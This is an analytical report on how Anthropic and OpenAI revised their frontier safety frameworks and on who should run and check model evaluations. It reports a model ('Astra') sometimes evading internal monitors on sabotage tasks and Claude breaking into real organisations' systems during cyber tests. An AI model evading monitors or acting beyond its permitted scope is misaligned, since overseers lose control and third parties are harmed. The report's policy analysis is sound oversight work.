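Anthropic has replaced some of its old commitments with a published list of goals for its safety work, the Frontier Safety Roadmap. The goals are "not hard commitments", and the company grades its own progress. In April, it announced that it had met two of them by launching a set of "moonshot" research projects on security and finishing an internal report on how changing its data retention policies could improve its safeguards.

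Both are easy to verify from inside the company, but neither shows that anything is safer. A company can launch a research project that fails. Anthropic later replaced the launch goal with more detailed goals for the projects, which should be more informative. Another goal is much better because it depends on a result. Anthropic wants its own methods for finding ways around its safeguards to outperform the hundreds of people in its bug bounty programme, who are paid for finding them. Anthropic could plausibly miss this goal, and missing it would be informative.

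Roadmaps and thresholds differ in what happens after a failure. Under the old policy, a company without adequate safeguards was supposed to stop. If Anthropic misses a roadmap goal, it has to report the miss. Williams and Freund quote the company as saying this would "reflect poorly" on it. That may be enough to motivate staff, but it wouldn't stop a release.

### Whether honesty makes up for a weaker promise

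Anthropic's new policy asks developers for a "strong argument" that their models are safe, without listing the tests or safeguards that would suffice. Critics can point to the company's own acknowledgment that one developer's idea of good risk assessment "may be very different from another's". Outsiders can hold a company to even a crude threshold, because a model has either crossed it or not, whereas a company can always claim to have a strong argument.

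The end of Anthropic's pause commitment is a separate loss. Williams and Freund think it makes the company more likely to deploy models with unacceptable risks, because a company that breaks a public promise to pause faces far more scrutiny than one that publishes a worrying report. A real pause would also have shown governments that Anthropic took the danger seriously. Williams and Freund expect some rivals to use the change as an excuse to weaken their own rules without becoming more transparent.

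They nevertheless came to support the update, after an initially "rather negative" reaction. They think Anthropic had three options. It could have kept the promise and paused, which would have let rivals overtake it. It could have kept the promise and used the footnote to avoid pausing, which would have tempted it to play down the risk. Or it could drop the promise, explain why, and disclose more. They prefer the last option because they already doubted that Anthropic would pause, and a promise that nobody will keep is misleading.

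Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on version 3.0, has defended it in similar terms. Williams and Freund report that he calls the move away from implied promises to pause the biggest change in the new version, and argues that enough regulation to solve the problem is unlikely. They reply that if only regulation can solve it, Anthropic should be pushing harder for regulation.

The defence of dropping the promise to pause is strong, because if Anthropic wasn't going to stop, everyone is better off knowing. But it doesn't justify removing the threshold. Anthropic could have dropped the promise and still announced whether each new model could do the work of an entry-level researcher. Even an admission that it could no longer tell would have been useful to a government deciding whether to act. Its sabotage reports and Risk Reports supply some of this information, and Williams and Freund know of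 no other frontier developer that explains its decisions to proceed in such a structured way. But the reports don't give a simple answer that outsiders can track from one model to the next.

Williams and Freund also point out that Anthropic hasn't weakened any safeguard already in place. The update lowered only what the company promises to do in future. That counts against the most cynical explanation, that Anthropic wanted only to save money, because it could have saved some immediately by weakening existing safeguards.

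### OpenAI's framework

In December 2023, OpenAI published the first version of its Preparedness Framework, which tied decisions about deployment and development to a model's level of risk (OpenAI, 2023). In February 2025, the company announced that it would revise the thresholds later that year (OpenAI, 2025), and it published *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) that April.

OpenAI's new version kept two levels, High and Critical, and the standard at each was whether safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk. OpenAI also tightened its rules by requiring a report on the safeguards as well as one on the model's capabilities. It said that models were now improving without major new training runs, so it needed automated tests that it could run more often.

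OpenAI also stopped tracking persuasion, which had its own thresholds in 2023. Under those thresholds, a model reached the Critical level if it could convince almost anyone to act on a belief that went against their interests. OpenAI decided to track a danger only if it was plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either instantaneous or impossible to remedy, and concluded that persuasion didn't qualify. It would handle the problem through other policies, such as limits on using its products for political campaigns. In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, Mowshowitz found this unconvincing. He agreed that society would have to respond to persuasive AI in many ways, but thought OpenAI should still watch for it.

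OpenAI introduced the criteria and removed the persuasion category in the same revision, so readers cannot tell whether it wrote the criteria first and then applied them. The announcement also does not rate current models against the old persuasion thresholds. If every model was far below them, OpenAI gained little by dropping them, but readers cannot check this without a rating.

OpenAI also added a clause that lets it adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It must first confirm that the risks have changed, acknowledge the adjustment publicly, and judge that the change doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It also promises to keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's. These conditions are tighter than those in Anthropic's footnote, although OpenAI decides for itself whether it has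 met them.

The most useful criticism at the time, in AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, was about the safeguards. AI Lab Watch thought the new version was clearer about how tests and protections fit together, and much better on the risk of misaligned models inside the company. But it objected that OpenAI hadn't specified how sure it needed to be that its safeguards worked, so the framework wasn't "much of a commitment". The missing standard became important when a model reached the Critical level.

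### Astra and the announced rewrite

On August 7, 2026, OpenAI announced that it couldn't rule out Critical cyber capabilities in Astra. Eleven days later, with Astra's status still undecided, the company said it would "evolve" its framework and needed an approach that "builds on and extends beyond" it. Constantin's news report on the announcement described the framework as mostly dating from 2023 and no longer suited to the systems OpenAI was building.

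On September 1, OpenAI declared Astra Critical under its existing framework, although it was revising that framework at the time. Because Astra was valuable and close to the highest threshold, an outsider might reasonably have feared that the company would use the revision to avoid that classification.

In the same announcement, OpenAI concluded that Astra's safeguards were good enough for release. It released the model two days later, 27 days after saying that it couldn't rule out the Critical level. A limited set of organisations got access first, and paying ChatGPT customers were to follow "in the coming days", according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026).

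So OpenAI kept the capability threshold, and its decision to release Astra depended on the looser standard for safeguards. OpenAI published a lot of evidence for its view, including Astra's improved refusal of jailbreaks. But the September 1 announcement gives no figure that Astra had to reach, so nobody outside the company can tell whether OpenAI would have delayed the release again if Astra had refused 80% of those requests instead of 91.5%.

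On the day it released Astra, OpenAI disclosed that the model's reasoning was harder to monitor than Sol's. When testers asked Astra to carry out certain sabotage tasks, it could sometimes evade the company's internal monitors. Monitoring was one of the safeguards OpenAI relied on. The company said that it had found this mostly by instructing the model to evade detection, and that Astra was less likely than Sol to break safety rules overall. This is a reasonable argument, and OpenAI deserves credit for disclosing the problem. But without a standard set in advance, readers can't tell what monitoring results would have stopped the release.

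A dispute about staffing has made OpenAI's motives harder to judge. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, relayed a Financial Times report that at the end of July OpenAI had disbanded the team that assessed catastrophic risks, while streamlining before selling shares to the public. OpenAI denied disbanding the team and said its research leaders for each type of risk all reported to its head of safety. In both accounts, senior staff are responsible for separate risks. Even if the Financial Times was right, the reorganised staff still gave the company an unwelcome verdict on Astra about a month later.

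OpenAI doesn't appear to have published the new framework by early December. Three months after announcing the rewrite, it still used the High and Critical levels in its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), dated November 17. It applied these old thresholds to its own disadvantage, rating GPT-6.2 Astra High for AI self-improvement and Critical for cybersecurity, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026).

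### What the record can settle about motives

| Revision | What the company knew | Which way it moved the requirements | Old rule's verdict, as published with or before the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, October 2024 | It had fallen short of its own rules in four ways | Mostly looser, with a new threshold | Shortfalls reported |
| Anthropic, March and May 2025 | ASL-3 was about to take effect | Mixed in March, looser in May | Not reported |
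| Anthropic, February 2026 | Opus 4.6 was hard to clear on AI research | Looser on action, stricter on disclosure | Reported two weeks earlier |
| Anthropic, July 2026 | People had found a case that the wording didn't settle | Looser on AI research | Not reported |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | Its models would approach High in biology by June | Mixed | Not reported |
| OpenAI, August 2026 | Astra might be Critical | Unknown until OpenAI publishes | Reported, against the company |

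Anthropic's revisions have mostly loosened what the company must do about a dangerous model and tightened what it must tell people about one. This fits the company's own explanation, that one company can't bear the burden of safety alone but can at least be open about the danger. It also fits a less flattering explanation, that disclosure is easier than stopping. Both explanations would lead to the same documents, so studying the documents more closely won't show which is right.

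Internal records might show whether Opus 4.6's results prompted Anthropic to drop the entry-level researcher threshold. The timing would look like a coincidence if staff had proposed the change a year before the model, but not if they first raised it when the results came in. Some record of the discussions probably exists, because Anthropic's policy requires the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer to propose changes and the board to approve them. But the company doesn't have to publish a new version until the day it takes effect, which leaves outsiders no time to ask for that record or object beforehand.

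Companies can make their motives for revising a framework matter less by publishing a model's ratings under both the old and new versions. OpenAI has an unusually good opportunity to do this, because it has already rated Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra under its old framework and can rate them again when it publishes the new one. If Astra is still Critical, or needs even stronger safeguards, the new framework will have passed a hard test. If Astra falls below the top level, OpenAI will have to explain what it has learned about the model since September.

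## Who should run the evaluations and who should check them

Revising a test well requires inside knowledge, which the people who train a model are best placed to supply. They usually notice a new ability first, and they have logs and unreleased checkpoints that outsiders rarely see. But the decision about whether the model has crossed a threshold should be independent of the developer, because finding that it has can delay a product for months. Critics of developmental evaluation worried that evaluators would favour a programme they had helped to shape. The same concern applies to an AI company's own testers, who may also own shares in the company.

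Each of the four usual arrangements gives up some closeness or some distance.

| | Developer's own team | Outsider with brief access | Outsider embedded in the company | Government body |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What it can see | Almost everything | The model's answers, often its reasoning, and whatever the company shares | Internal tools, documents and staff | What the company agrees to show or the law requires |
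| How long it has | All of development | Days or weeks | Months | Days or weeks before release, longer afterwards |
| Who pays | The company | The company, donors or a government | The same | Taxpayers |
| What it may publish | What the company approves | Often a summary that the company has reviewed | Its conclusions, with redactions | Its findings, minus secrets |
| How it fails | It has a stake in the answer | It misses whatever takes longer to find | It grows close to the company and can't show its evidence | It lacks powers or skilled staff, or comes under political pressure |

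### The developer's own team

In July 2026, Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts of cyber evaluations and reported three incidents in which Claude had broken into real organisations' systems. It described them as closer to operational failures, because Claude seemed to believe it was in a simulation. In August, while preparing files for METR to investigate, staff found a batch of transcripts that the search had missed, which contained a fourth incident. After more analysis, Anthropic also revised its diagnosis, concluding that Claude had been too ready to dismiss evidence that the targets were real.

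Anthropic, not METR, found the missing batch, and it did so because it had to hand over its files. An outside check can therefore improve a company's work before the outsider has read anything. But Anthropic then scanned 481 million transcripts for similar cases, which only the company could have done. Outsiders make mistakes too. All four incidents happened in tests built by the same outside partner, with internet access left on by accident.

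### A few days or weeks of access

In a January 2026 study, Charnock and colleagues describe three levels of access for outside evaluators. At the lowest level, evaluators can question the model and read its answers but learn little else. At the middle level, they can also train the model further, see the probabilities it assigns to possible next words, and learn how the company ran its own tests. At the highest, they can also inspect the model's internal workings and read the company's full evaluation reports. Charnock and colleagues suggest the lowest level for minor updates and the highest for big jumps in capability or releases that depend on the result.

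The EU's code of practice treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations. According to Charnock and colleagues, evaluators with one to three weeks can often find only obvious vulnerabilities. They can try basic prompts and public benchmarks, but usually lack time to design a new test, adapt an old one, build a scaffold or repeat a failed run. Short access may therefore be enough to confirm a danger, but it is a poor way to rule one out. It also leaves outside evaluators using tests that may already be out of date.

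These conclusions come from earlier research and discussions with experts, not from an experiment that varied the time, but METR's experience supports them. In June, METR (2026) ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and couldn't put an upper limit on the model's abilities without developing more hard tasks. For Mythos 5.1 in September, METR (2026) had 10 business days of access, half the code's figure. It relied mainly on background knowledge and on what Anthropic told it, including scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with an employee. Anthropic could review and edit the summary before METR signed off on it. The September assessment was therefore closer to a review of Anthropic's evidence than to an independent test.

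Longer access takes up the company's staff time and can delay a release. The model may also change during those 20 days, so that evaluators are testing a version nobody will use.

Deeper access may partly make up for a short visit. METR's *Updates* page lists two three-week exercises, at Anthropic in March and at OpenAI in October. In each, one or two researchers attacked the company's systems for monitoring its AI agents and found several new vulnerabilities. These exercises tested monitoring rather than dangerous capabilities, but they suggest that three weeks inside a company can be far more useful than three weeks of sending questions to its model.

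### Evaluators inside the company

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (October 15, 2026) announced that a METR team had begun receiving "employee-like access" and that METR would publish its risk assessments. Anthropic wants evaluators who understand how tests can go wrong, hold no equity in the company, and don't depend on it financially or operationally.

EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the six employees have company equipment, workspace in Anthropic's offices and access similar to that of Anthropic's own risk assessors. Anthropic can't veto their findings, but it can require redactions within agreed categories of sensitive information, and it decides what falls into them.

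METR is fairly independent financially. It is funded mostly by donations, and it takes no money from AI companies and refuses donations from employees of frontier developers. However, it uses a lot of free tokens from the companies it studies.

The bigger problem is that readers may not see the evidence behind an evaluator's conclusions. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) appeared three weeks after the announcement. Anthropic could redact any non-public information, and METR could disclose that Anthropic had made redactions. METR was free to share its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying that this evidence could help other developers move faster. Redactions had mattered much less in the spring, when METR ran a pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR's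 *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* states that, apart from exceptions noted in the text, nothing redacted was important to its conclusions. As evaluators get access to more confidential information, the public may have to take more of their reasoning on trust.

The deeper access led to a public disagreement. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from its July models were low, but finds it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public and private versions of Anthropic's report. In the public version, the company wrote that AI was speeding up its research "but not yet by a factor of 2". Only in the private version did it disclose that its central estimate was just below 2 and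 that it thought the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated that one of the company's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97.

In September, before that review came out, Gyges (2026) argued in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is not. METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to AI company employees, and that it works from a research centre that hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that an accountant with such ties would probably have to withdraw from an audit. Gyges also thinks that METR has too few staff, and that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has over it.

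METR contradicted Anthropic in November, which is some evidence against the worry about social ties, though one disagreement doesn't settle the matter. Gyges is right about authority, because Anthropic can send embedded evaluators away. Anthropic compares them to the examiners who work inside banks, but a bank can't send its examiners away. Anthropic aims to propose by December 15 how governments could support embedded evaluators, including their funding, access and independence.

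### A government body

A government can give evaluators powers that a company can't withdraw. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a report by Singer, Ziosi and colleagues for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, describes California's law on frontier AI as an early version of this. Companies design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence behind them, and government bodies can verify the companies' claims. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues think California still needs a stronger supply of evaluators for this to work.

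Britain's AI Security Institute shows what a well-funded public body can do. It could afford to build Zero Energy, and it has kept its own series of results across several companies' models. But it published the Zero Energy results about three months after OpenAI released Astra, too late to affect that release. When it had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5, it was no better placed than any other outside evaluator with so little time. In July its agents attacked real organisations, which shows that public evaluators also need someone to check them. A government that wants its own country's AI companies to succeed may also not welcome bad results for them.

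### What reviews and audits cover

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy requires an outside review of a Risk Report if the report covers a "highly capable" model and the public version has significant redactions. Anthropic gives reviewers a nearly unredacted report within a week of giving it to its board, and asks for public comments within 30 days. Reviewers assess whether the report contains enough information, how strong its reasoning is, and whether the redactions are reasonable. They also say where they disagree and what would reduce the risk. Reviewers can't have a financial interest in Anthropic, and they can't be related to, romantically involved with or living with its staff.

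The trigger for review is weak because Anthropic itself decides whether a model counts as highly capable. The company must reach that unwelcome conclusion before the policy requires it to let anyone check its judgment. Since version 3.2, the Long-Term Benefit Trust can also request a review, which helps. Anthropic has gone beyond the policy's requirements by giving METR its February and August reports. In May, METR (2026) found that the February report didn't adequately support its conclusion about automated research, and published an updated review in anticipation of changes to the report.

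But these reviews are slow. METR published its verdict on the July 15 models on November 5, just over 16 weeks later. If the length of task that models can complete doubles every 3.6 months, it would have doubled by then.

The policy doesn't call for reviewers to examine changes to the tests. A reviewer who noticed on their own that a test had become easier could criticise the report's reasoning. Anthropic also commissions a third party about once a year to check whether it followed the policy's main procedures. That review excludes "substantive outcomes", and the policy requires a public log of changes to the policy but not to the tests. Anthropic could therefore replace a hard test with an easy one and still pass the review.

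Illinois will require annual independent audits of large frontier developers from 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). If auditors check only that a company followed its own framework, they will catch a bad change to its tests only if the framework has rules about such changes. Illinois could avoid this by having auditors read the record of test changes as well as the results.

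### A proposal for dividing the work

What follows is a proposal, not a description of anything a company or government does now. It divides the work among three groups:

- **Adapters** write and revise the tests. They are the developer's own staff, with help from embedded evaluators, and they log each change with its reason and what they knew about the model's scores.
- **Keepers** hold the thresholds and the change record. They decide whether a model has crossed a threshold, and nobody can loosen a rule without their approval. They should work for a regulator, or for a body independent of AI companies until a regulator exists.
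- **Checkers** rerun a sample of the tests. They come from a different evaluator or a government institute, and they choose the sample themselves.

An organisation such as METR could adapt evaluations at one company and check them at another, but it shouldn't do both at the same company.

If keepers had read Anthropic's private August report and the burden of proof had been on the company, an estimate just below 2 that could plausibly be higher wouldn't have cleared the models. The keepers would have announced that Anthropic couldn't rule out having crossed the threshold, and the safeguards for that threshold would have applied.

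Checkers can rerun a fairly small sample of the results if they choose it well. Suppose a company reports 60 results, and six are wrong in a way that a rerun would reveal. Rerunning 10 at random has a 68% chance of including at least one of the six, and rerunning 20 has a 92% chance. But if the verdict depends on a single wrong result, a random 10 will include it only 17% of the time. So checkers should always rerun the tests that decided the verdict, then pick others at random.

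Rerunning automated tests is cheap compared with building them. Twelve runs of GPT-6.2 Astra on Zero Energy, at the median cost of $168 each, come to about $2,000. Nobody is going to repeat an eight-week laboratory trial with 153 people just to check it, so checkers would have to watch some of the work and reanalyse the raw data. Donors could pay for a pilot period, since METR raised about $71 million in commitments in six months. A compulsory levy on developers would be better in the long run, because no company could stop paying after a bad verdict.

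Secrecy is less of a problem for keepers than for embedded evaluators, because keepers need the rules, the scores and the reasons for each change, but seldom need to know how the company trains its models. In the August example, keepers could have published their verdict without revealing Anthropic's estimate.

Checkers pose a greater security risk because they need the secret tasks and a model with its safeguards off. METR (2026) limits information about unreleased models to the researchers directly involved, who refer to the models by codename. But in 2026 attackers stole one of METR's access keys for public models, and they later probed its public systems, although METR believes they got nothing sensitive. Running the checks on secure computers at the company or a government institute would be safer. Charnock and colleagues add that evaluators who work with several developers could unintentionally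 carry know-how from one to another. Checkers who rerun finished tests would pick up less of it than evaluators who sit with the research teams.

**The small number of qualified people** is the most serious objection. Putting six people inside each of the four companies in METR's spring pilot would take 24, and METR lists 27 technical staff. People also move between evaluation work and AI companies. One person who helped write *Trust but Verify* now works at Anthropic, and one who advised on it works at OpenAI. A waiting period before such moves would protect independence but deter some experts from evaluation work. The AI Security Institute and METR are the obvious candidates to check each other, but the institute is one of METR's funders.

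The proposal needs more people than the current system, but they don't all need the same rare skills. Keepers mostly need to understand statistics and read a change record closely, and they can ask the checkers when a technical reason is hard to judge. If there aren't enough people for every role, governments should appoint the keepers first. A few people with a dated copy of the rules could make it much harder for a company to move a threshold quietly, even before anyone is available to rerun its tests.
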